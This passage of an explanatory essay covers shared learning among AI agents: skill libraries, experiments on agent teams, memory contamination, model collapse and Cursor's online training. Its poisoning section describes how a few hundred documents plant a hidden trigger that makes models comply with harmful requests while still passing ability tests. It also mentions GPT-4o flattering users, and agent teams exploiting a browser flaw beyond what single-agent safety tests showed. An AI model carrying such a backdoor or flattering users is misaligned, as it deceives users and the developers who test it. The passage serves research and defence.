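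Adding skills can make the right one harder to find, because more of them resemble one another. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) lists duplicates, inconsistent links between skills and weak coverage among the problems of a growing shared library. Two notes about the booking site might give the same instruction to enter the postcode first, in different words, while a third might report that the site has dropped the requirement. A search for help with the site could return any of them. *EvoClawBench* found that the number of skills an agent had written didn't explain how well it did. An otherwise useful skill can also contain an unsafe procedure. Mao, Zhao and colleagues found this in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) with every combination of agent and learning method they tried.

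Somebody therefore has to merge and delete entries. WikiSkill has no automatic way to prune its wiki, and Tang and colleagues expect that longer runs may need one. Shivam writes in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* that Microsoft's researchers see the same difficulty with raw records of past interactions, which fill up with irrelevant material as they grow. Their system PlugMem extracts facts and skills from the records and stores those instead. In a separate Microsoft service for agents, stored procedures improved results by about 5 per cent in the company's own tests.

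Testing also takes more computation, since each change to a library requires running tasks again. Shivam describes how Google's Dream-RSI might reduce this by recording earlier attempts at a problem and trying out new search strategies on the recording. Google reports that it needed up to 162 times fewer calls to the agent than one existing system. But a recording contains only the results of steps that an agent took, so a skill that tells agents to do something new would still need a live test.

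## Experiments with agents working together on one task

Unlike a skill library, which helps later agents, run-time cooperation helps agents during the task itself. A team of five agents uses roughly five times as much computation as one agent, and a single agent also does better with more computation, because it can think for longer or attempt the task five times and submit its most common answer. An experiment therefore has to give the single agent as much computation as the team to show that cooperation itself helps.

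### Four ways to organize a team

Most teams use one of four arrangements:

- Independent agents work on the same task without contact, and a program combines their results. Three agents might each research a company's prospects, and the program would join their reports.
- A central coordinator divides the work among agents that report only to it. It could send one agent to the company's accounts, another to the news and another to its competitors, then write the report itself.
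- Peers exchange messages directly. Three agents might each suggest the cause of a software fault, read one another's suggestions and revise their own before voting.
- A mix has a coordinator, but its workers can also talk to each other. Three agents translating chapters of a manual could agree on technical terms among themselves.

### Tests of 260 configurations

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared all four arrangements with a single agent. The researchers, mostly from Google and MIT, published results for 180 configurations in December 2025 and later extended the study to 260. Each configuration combines a model, an arrangement and one of six benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and most teams had three working agents. All arrangements had the same tools and task instructions, and the researchers aimed to give each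 the same total budget.

| Task | Single agent's success | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (coordinator) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (peers) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (peers) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal commands | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (coordinator) |
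| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (mix) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Step-by-step planning | 56.8% | −39.1% (mix) | −70.0% (independent) |

The changes are relative, so the 80.8 per cent gain in finance is a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent of tasks. Teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average across all benchmarks and arrangements.

The financial questions divide easily into parts. A single agent looked at the news, then company filings, then other sources one at a time, and didn't cover enough of them. A coordinator assigned news, filings and business operations to different agents and combined their findings. The planning tasks, set in the game Minecraft, don't divide this way. To build a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted the wall in three turns. A coordinated team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and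 a third craft the wall, but crafting was the only substantial work, because looking up the recipe takes a moment and every agent can already see the inventory.

It is unclear how closely the computing budgets matched. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every arrangement. But their settings allowed a single agent at most 10 steps, three peers a total of 27, and a coordinator's three workers a total of 45. Their figures for successes per token also imply that coordinated teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents. If the teams did have more computation, their losses in planning are even more striking, but it may explain part of their gain in finance.

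### Coordination costs and errors

| Arrangement | Average turns per task | Tasks solved | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Peers | 26.1 | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Coordinator | 27.7 | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Mix | 44.3 | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Teams of peers and coordinated teams needed nearly four times as many turns as a single agent to solve about the same share of tasks. With a fixed budget, the turns agents use for instructions or reports leave fewer for the task. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows with team size to the power 1.7, and conclude that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too little of the budget left for its own reasoning. That limit isn't firm, because one of Google's weaker models did best with seven agents in their test of team sizes.

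The error figures estimate, from the record of each run, how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate caused. The figure of 17 for independent agents therefore doesn't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63.0 per cent of tasks, only 1.2 times the 53.4 per cent that single agents failed.

The difference probably comes from checking. The program that combined the independent agents' work joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so one agent's mistake went straight into the result. A coordinator reads the reports before merging them and can notice a contradiction or a gap. Agents working alone forgot facts they had already established in 15.8 to 25.2 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent for coordinated teams. A vote among independent agents would also catch some mistakes, so the figure of 17.2 probably reflects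 this way of combining results more than it reflects independence.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Coordination adds overhead to every task but can help only on those a single agent would fail, so a team has less to gain when the single agent is better. On software repair, the small model GPT-5-nano solved 5 per cent of tasks alone and 25 to 35 per cent in teams, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70 per cent alone to between 30 and 55 per cent in teams.

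Chance may explain part of this pattern. The software and terminal benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so a single agent could score low by chance and make any team look good by comparison. The pattern also has exceptions, such as office work, where peers did better than a single agent even though it already solved 62.9 per cent of the tasks. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the term that measures it was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105) in a stricter test that allowed for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. The result that held up in that test shows only that performance is higher where a single agent does well.

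### How far the results predict

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and measures of coordination. They tested it by fitting it to four fifths of the configurations and predicting success rates for the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every configuration's rate. These predictions accounted for a little over a third of the variation in success rates (a cross-validated R-squared of 0.373).

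Most of that predictive power comes from model ability, tools and the number of agents. A simpler equation using only those three reached 0.360, so all the coordination measures and their interactions added just 0.013. The configurations that the full equation had to predict also came from the same six benchmarks. It predicted success rates poorly when the researchers left out a whole benchmark.

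The equation was better at predicting which arrangement would work best. It identified the best one for 87 per cent of the configurations that weren't used to fit it, compared with 20 per cent for random choice and 54 per cent for a rule using only the model's ability. This is useful to someone who has already measured how teams do on a particular kind of task, but it doesn't establish that the equation works for new tasks or models. For three newer models tested on web research, it wrongly predicted every time that the mixed arrangement would be best.

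### Ten searches or ten steps

A made-up example shows why the structure of the task matters. A user wants the cheapest room in a city, which means checking ten booking sites. Each site takes 10 turns, so a single agent needs 100. Ten agents and a coordinator share the same 100 turns but use 20 of them for instructions and reports, which leaves 8 turns per site. Suppose an agent finds a site's best price 95 per cent of the time with 10 turns and 90 per cent of the time with 8.

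The team is then slightly more likely to miss the cheapest room. But it finishes in the time 28 turns take, even if the coordinator handles its messages one by one, and a mistake by one agent affects only one site. The team also becomes more accurate than the single agent if the single agent's work gets worse as its context fills up. A single agent that finds the best price 95 per cent of the time on the first five sites and 80 per cent on the last five averages 87.5 per cent, compared with the team's 90.

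Now the user wants a train journey with ten legs, and each departure depends on the previous arrival. No agent can start until the one before it has finished, so a team saves no time, and a mistake in one leg ruins the journey. If a single agent gets each leg right 95 per cent of the time, it plans the whole journey correctly with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent. Ten agents need nine handovers. If each handover loses a necessary detail 3 per cent of the time, the team's chance is 0.95¹⁰ × 0.97⁹, or 46 per cent. A coordinator that catches half the mistakes in the legs raises this to 59 per cent, which is still slightly below the single agent's chance, and uses extra turns.

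*When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents shared an eight-step calculation, one step each. They failed in all ten runs because they never settled whether to round at every step or only at the end. They discussed rounding in every run, but the decision lay between two agents' steps and neither agent was responsible for it.

### One agent with the same budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to outperform a team at equal budgets. An agent writes its messages from its context, so a message can't contain more information about the answer than that context does, just as a weight change can't contain more than the data behind it. An agent that has the full context and uses it perfectly can therefore do at least as well as any team that works from messages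 about it.

Researchers compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts, giving each the same limit on thinking tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent and the teams 33.3 to 38.8. With 10,000 tokens, they were nearly equal, with the single agent at 42.6 per cent and the best kind of team at 42.3. A team did better than the single agent when the researchers replaced 70 per cent of the context with random words, perhaps because working in separate steps helped it filter them out.

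The argument assumes that one agent already has all the information. In the hotel search nobody has it at the start, and ten agents can gather it faster than one. But dividing the information creates a different problem, because the agents then have to tell one another what they know. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) gave five copies of a small model different parts of the evidence for a four-way choice. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A single copy with all the evidence scored 92.5 per cent. In 94 per cent of cases, at least one agent left out something that it alone knew.

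Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies of agent teams. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts and combine them, usually by a vote. In eight of the nine studies, teams did worse on average than baselines with several attempts or a matched resource. Six of the studies were sceptical audits, so these results don't show how often teams fail in general.

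*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports small gains at comparable computation. Repeated attempts by one model reached at most 68.7 per cent, debate 70.0 per cent, and a team of five different models 71.4 per cent. Some of the team's gain may come from combining different models, which can also be done by voting, without exchanging messages. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of a planner, an executor and a critic only matched a single agent, despite using two to three times the computation.

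### The strongest case for teams

The best evidence for cooperation at equal budgets comes from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The experiments used 12 difficult tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics processors and writing formal proofs, where an automatic scorer can grade every attempt. Each agent ran the same 27-billion-parameter model for 12 hours. Agents in a team had no leader or assigned roles but could post notes on a shared forum.

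The researchers tested three ways of using 100 agents: running them all independently and keeping the best result, putting them all in one team, and forming ten teams of ten and keeping the best team's result. The ten teams beat the 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat the single large team by 8 to 30 per cent on all four tasks where the researchers tested it.

A simple formula explains most of this. If results vary around an average *μ* with standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* results is on average

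*μ* + *σa*

where *a* is about 1.54 for ten results and 2.51 for a hundred. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. Teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7 for the best of 100 agents and 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1 for the best of ten teams. A single team of 100 produces only one result, so it gains nothing from variation.

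The comparison also separates the benefit of sharing from the benefit of running more agents. On the same task, the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1 points, ten fewer than a team of ten that ran for the same time. Agents on the forum labelled approaches that worked or failed, and in one run six of eight teammates adopted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Doubling a single agent's session from 6 hours to 12 helped much less, raising its average only from 52.0 to 52.7.

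Adding a manager made the teams worse on all three tasks that Wang and colleagues discuss, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. Kim and colleagues, however, found coordinators useful for containing errors. The difference may be due to the automatic scorer in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which already lets every agent see whether a solution works. Most requests to an assistant have no such scorer, so choosing the best of ten teams' answers would be a separate problem. The results also rest on only 10 or 11 teams per task, and on one to five runs for each larger team size.

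One of the 12 tasks was to exploit a known flaw in a web browser. Single agents averaged 3.75 out of 16, and teams of ten averaged 5.40. Wang and colleagues warn that safety tests of single agents may understate what groups can do. A group could therefore be more capable than its developer's tests showed, even if no agent's weights change and the agents keep nothing they learned after the task ends.

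Other favourable results from 2026 are harder to interpret. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams of four or five workers wrote better programs than a single agent, but at a substantially higher cost. *SwarmResearch* (2026) matched spending at $50 per task and beat a rival system on 10 of 15 tasks, but the rival was also a team rather than a single agent.

### Models trained to work in groups

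Most of the models in these tests had probably had little training in teamwork, so newer ones might not have the same limits. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct a swarm, which *SwarmBench* (2026) defines as one coordinator that creates sub-agents during the task and runs them in parallel. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the training rewarded good results and added bonuses, whose weight changed during training, for parallel work and for finishing. K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps, and its successor, K2.6, can direct up to 300 over 4,000 steps.

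Those numbers suggest that groups of agents can take on longer jobs without human help, but they don't show that 300 agents do better than one with the same budget. Moonshot also hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

Training may help a model recognize which steps can run in parallel. *ParaAgent* (2026) found that a small model that ran steps in parallel, ignoring which ones depended on others, did no better than one working step by step. A model of the same size trained for parallel action beat systems using the much larger GPT-4.1 on tasks with several tools, but not on tasks with only one. Such training could keep an agent from splitting up the train journey, but the later legs would still depend on the earlier ones.

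Newer models without known training of this kind give mixed results. In Kim and colleagues' web research test, the best teams of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did about 40 per cent better than a single agent, while the best GPT-5.2 team did 7 per cent better. This fits the earlier pattern, since single Gemini agents scored well below the 45 per cent threshold and a single GPT-5.2 agent scored right at it. For every model tested in *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents did worse than one agent given both assignments. Success fell from 68.6 per cent with two cooperating agents to 30.0 per cent with four.

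*SoL-Pi* (2026) compared a single agent with teams of agents that had two hours to make a program run in as few machine cycles as possible. A single agent using GPT-5.6 Sol got the program down to 1,333 cycles for $39.20. A coordinator using the same model, with 20 workers using the related model GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 1,366 cycles for $82.12. Another team of the same size, with more efficient software around the workers, reached 1,127 cycles for $60.11. The second team's program took 15 per cent fewer cycles than the single agent's and cost 53 per cent more to produce. However, each setup was run only once, and nobody tested what the single agent could have done with the extra $21.

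## Experiments in which a shared pool makes systems worse

A shared pool spreads mistakes the same way it spreads fixes. If one copy wrongly records that the booking site no longer asks for a postcode, copies that read the note will fail at bookings they used to complete. Researchers have measured this damage by putting harmful material into training data and shared memories, and by letting material written in good faith reach the wrong user.

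### A few hundred bad documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a few malicious users could do harm even among millions, although averaging dilutes what any one copy contributes. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase.

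The attack's success depended on the number of harmful documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

The same held for fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a model into an assistant. Fine-tuning more closely resembles learning from users' sessions. Here the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally and scored about as well as before on standard tests, so a developer who checked only its abilities would not have noticed the problem.

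Dilution probably fails because clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it doesn't weaken the lesson. If that is right, a useful lesson about a rare event could also survive among billions of unrelated sessions, and a developer who discarded all rare patterns would lose it. In a pool of 10 million sessions a day, a rule that discards any pattern found in fewer than 0.1 per cent of them would stop 250 harmful sessions, but it would also discard the refund failure.

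Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and did not test whether their triggers survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the one trigger they followed. A defender has the advantage of acting second, because the attacker must commit to the harmful documents before the developer inspects the data and the model. However, a system that learns continuously from its users gives an attacker a new chance with every update.

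### Notes that are right for one user and wrong for the next

Shared text has the same weakness. According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), researchers have already found malicious skills in public registries. But Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *No Attacker Needed* that a pool can mislead people even without an attacker, using agents that serve several users from one shared memory.

In one of their examples, a user asks how many patients a hospital had last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent answers correctly and stores the exchange. The next user means the calendar year, so the right answer is zero, but the agent applies the stored meaning and answers two.

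The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. Some redefined a term, some changed how the agent processed data (for instance, by rounding costs), and some set a procedure. The researchers then gave the agent related tasks from other users, all of which it could solve with a clean memory. The table shows how often the stored convention spoiled the result.

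| Setting | Redefined term | Data processing | Procedure | Overall | Overall, with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital database MIMIC-III | 59.3% | 68.9% | 44.4% | 59.6% | 41% |
| Hospital database eICU | 88.9% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 83.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 57.4% | 6% |

These rates don't show how often the problem would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and chose tasks that were likely to trigger them. All the tests also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. But the tests do show that the agent seldom checked whether a stored convention applied to the new user. In the tests on the eICU database, 98 per cent of the failures were confident wrong answers, which a user would have no reason to question.

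For the last column, a language model rewrote each exchange before storage to remove anything that applied only to one user. This worked well in Slack, where the memory was all conversation. In the hospital databases, the memory also held program code, and the rewriting could delete a sentence about rounding but leave the rounding command in place. Procedures were the hardest to remove because they shape the whole program. On MIMIC-III, rewriting lowered the rate for procedures only from 44 to 41 per cent.

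A larger model may not solve this. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports tests of 20 models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, all of which were vulnerable to contamination of their stored state. The models tended to correct false facts that contradicted their own knowledge. This helps little with false notes about the quirks of a booking site or a hospital's way of counting, because the model has no knowledge of its own to check them against.

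### Learning from its own output

Much of what a pool collects is the model's own output, because users' sessions contain its answers and a model usually writes the notes in a skill library. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues examined what happens when each generation of a model trains on the output of the one before. They found a decline they call model collapse, in which the model first loses rare cases and, in the extreme, produces output that bears little resemblance to the original data.

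Chance alone can cause the first stage. Suppose one session in 1,000 is about a refund dispute, and each new model trains on 1,000 sessions that its predecessor generated. Suppose also that each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data. The chance that a training set contains no dispute is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. A model trained on that set never generates a dispute, so no later model can learn about one. After ten generations, the chance that disputes have disappeared is about 84 per cent.

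Shumailov and colleagues confirmed the decline in a small language model, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and then on its own output for up to nine generations. When they kept a random tenth of the original text in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data. They analysed a simple linear model with three ways of handling data. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of error. If all data accumulate, the newest output makes up only 1/*i* of the data in generation *i* and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded however many generations there are. The third method, in which the data set grows at the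 same rate but contains only the latest model's output, falls between these two.

| Generation | Output replaces old data | Larger and larger sets of output only | Everything accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error, and those in the last column are upper limits. More data therefore helps, but the error stays bounded only if the original data are kept.

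Experiments with language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters gave the same result. Replacing the data made each generation worse, while accumulating it kept the error steady or lowered it. The original data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows that keeping a fixed starting set helps even when models wrote it. In a test with images of faces, accumulating data only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

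Part of the dispute since then has been about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and counted eight definitions. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on developers deleting their real data, but they regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

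Researchers have not settled how much real data a developer needs. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves, for a simple statistical model, that any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse in the long run, although learning slows as the share approaches zero. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) uses a different mathematical approach and concludes that developers need more real data than earlier work implied. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a share that prevents collapse in the long run can be far too small over the next ten generations.

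Generated text can help when mixed with ordinary text in the right proportion. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Meta researchers trained more than 1,000 models. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse on many kinds of text.

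A pool of real sessions is safer than these closed loops because users and websites keep adding information that the model didn't produce. A booking site, for example, accepts or rejects a date regardless of what the model predicted. The risk is greater when a model writes a lesson, evaluates it without outside checks and then trains on it. Keeping the original data, like replay, would require storing users' sessions.

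### Mistakes that all the copies share

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, found that models trained on one another's outputs can pick up concepts missing from their own data, but that their performance on shared tasks converges. That convergence matters for a pool because copies often have to check one another's work, and checking works only if they make different mistakes.

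Three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and decide by majority. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If the judges are identical, they always agree, and the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge. If they act as one judge on half the questions and independently on the rest, it is right 84.8 per cent of the time.

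Different models already behave somewhat like the identical judges. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) showed how similar their answers are, even to open-ended requests. It reported that when 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor involving time, the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, rechecked this with 15 newer models and some of the original data. They found one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the new answers and the weaver in 13.6 per cent. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

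Their main criticism is of the similarity measure. The original study treated two answers as nearly the same if they scored above 0.8, but 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas also scored that high, just because they responded to the same request. Typical pairs did so two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, and four fifths is still a large share for one metaphor. Nobody collected human answers for comparison, and the recheck leaves open whether the hivemind is real. In the recheck, changing the prompt made answers more varied.

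Evidence about wrong answers is more relevant to checking, and it is stronger:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often gave the same answer when both were wrong. More accurate models agreed more, so better models may be worse at catching one another's mistakes.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, and the best single model scored 90.5. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.
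- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked three companies' models to forecast 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the formula for overlapping users, three such forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

The comparison on Colombian law slightly favors the best single model over voting, because identifying that model requires knowing the right answers. Copies of one model are likely to share even more mistakes than these models did. Voting over several attempts sometimes helps because random variation makes the attempts partly independent, but it can't help when the mistake is in a note that every attempt reads. Reports from a thousand copies that a note works are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand independent reports, unless something outside the model, such as the booking site, confirms them.

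### What a pool reveals about its users

A shared memory can expose one user's information to another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with synthetic users in which a search of the pooled memory returned other users' entries. Giving each user a separate store prevented this, as did checking who owned an entry before using it. These remedies suit private facts, but a note meant for everyone must have its private details removed before it enters the pool. Hu and colleagues add that a real service should obtain users' consent.

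Weight changes are harder to read, but they contain information about the data that produced them. In the two-copy example, A's change of +0.4 shows that A's data favour a weight above 1.0, and a real update contains a similar hint for every weight. Averaging hides one copy's change among the others, but anyone who knows the total of 1,000 changes and the total of 999 of them can find the remaining one by subtraction.

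Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against such inferences. A procedure satisfies it if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. For ε = 0.1 this factor is 1.11, and for ε = 1 it is 2.72, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. The usual method is to limit each person's influence and then add random noise.

The noise has little effect on lessons that many users share. When the procedure publishes the number of users who had a problem, it typically adds or subtracts about 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, if 200 users had a refund fail, the published count might be 190 or 210, and the developer would still notice the problem. A problem that only one user had would be lost in the noise.

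That loss follows from the privacy guarantee itself, so no cleverer method can avoid it. Suppose a pool has a 1 per cent chance of publishing a certain fix by mistake when nobody has needed it. With ε = 1, one user's session can raise this chance to 2.7 per cent at most. Sessions from *k* users can raise it by a factor of at most *e*^(*k*ε), so at least five users must have the same problem before the pool can publish the fix 90 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.1, at least 45 must have it. A very large service can meet that requirement even for the refund failure, which happens 200 times a day, but a company with a few hundred users may have to choose between protecting privacy and learning from rare problems.

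### Filters and the delay they add

Testing a change before release is the most direct protection, but it delays every good change. SkillClaw's overnight test, for example, holds a fix back until the next day. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long a bad note would otherwise go unnoticed.

Suppose a pool receives 100 new notes a day. Ninety-five are good, and each would prevent 200 failures a day. Five are bad, and each would cause 2,000 wrong answers a day until someone removed it. Testing every note for a day before release would stop four of the five bad notes, but the delay would allow 95 × 200 = 19,000 failures that the good notes would have prevented. If users would have spotted the bad notes within a day, the test prevents only 4 × 2,000 = 8,000 wrong answers. If nobody would have noticed them for ten days, it prevents 80,000. Testing is therefore most valuable against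 errors that go unnoticed, like those in the hospital database.

The test has to include the right tasks, though. The convention about "last year" would pass any test based on the first user's questions. Lan and colleagues' system reduces this problem by having all ten clients try each candidate, which requires ten sets of test runs. A model with a hidden trigger would probably still pass, because it behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

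*SkillScreen* (2026) presents a detector that checks a skill's text for malicious instructions before anyone uses it and refers high-scoring skills to a human reviewer. The detector doesn't cover harmful behaviour that appears only in the skill's accompanying program files. Scoring could be quick, but human review could become a bottleneck. If 10,000 skills arrived each day and the detector flagged 5 per cent, reviewers spending ten minutes on each flagged skill would need about 83 hours of work a day.

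Recording where a note came from helps when the note is valid only in some places. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes MemClaw, a commercial memory service that tracks where each entry came from, who may read it and which version is current. Yang and colleagues suggest labelling entries with the user and task they came from, and checking them again before using them for someone else. Storing a label should take almost no time, but the check adds work each time one user's note is used for another.

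Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't delay release, but it can't undo harm users have already suffered. An operator can delete a bad note at once, but restoring earlier weights, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, also loses the good lessons learned since. A developer who has kept the sessions and a record of where each came from can retrain without the harmful one, which takes about as much computation as the original updates.

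## Products that learn from their users

Current products differ in how widely and how quickly they share what they learn from one user. Much of the learning that users notice is memory for one person. ChatGPT and Claude can carry notes about a user from one conversation to the next, but those notes don't help other users.

Teams pool knowledge on a small scale. Programmers who use coding agents often keep a file of instructions with the project's code, and each team member's agent reads it before starting work. If one agent loses an hour because it ran the tests in the wrong order, somebody can add the right order to the file, and the team's other agents will avoid the mistake, though agents on other projects won't learn about it.

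Developers also use conversations to train the next version of a model. Under their 2025 terms, OpenAI could train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, and Anthropic asked users of its personal plans to choose whether to allow training on their chats. Neither company trained on business customers' chats by default.

A company can keep data without training on it. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping their users' data for 30 days to support its safety work, although it had agreed with several business customers to keep none. The article also describes a test in which the coding tool Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Users may therefore find it hard to judge how much of their work leaves their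 machine.

The fastest products update a model's weights within hours. The best-documented example is Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

### Cursor's code completion

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit every time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

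0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance is above 25 per cent. The real reward also takes into account the length of a suggestion and whether it leads to edits elsewhere in the code.

Training makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalized ones less likely. Each update must be calculated from suggestions made by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version and collect users' responses before it can calculate the next update. In September 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

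The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Together, these changes would increase the number of accepted suggestions by only about 1 per cent, whatever the starting rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would accept 38.4 per cent of them, or about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

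The model therefore got much better at recognizing when a programmer wouldn't want its suggestion. That skill is useful, but it doesn't show that the model could write code its predecessor couldn't. The accepted suggestions may also have become longer or better, but counting them doesn't measure that.

GitHub, a competitor, achieved a similar result without live rewards. It trained the model behind its Copilot assistant's edit suggestions on recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company, then used a large model to grade the suggestions and trained on the grades. An earlier model trained on finished code changes had done worse than a general-purpose model. Finished changes leave out the half-written lines and abandoned edits that a model has to deal with while someone is typing, whereas the recorded sessions include them.

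| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Copilot's May and November releases show much the same pattern as Cursor's, though the companies may count suggestions differently. Live learning evidently isn't necessary for this kind of gain, but it might make the gain easier to find, since GitHub tested nearly 30 candidate models over the summer before one was good enough to replace the May release. Neither company says what its method cost.

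### The five-hour loop behind Composer

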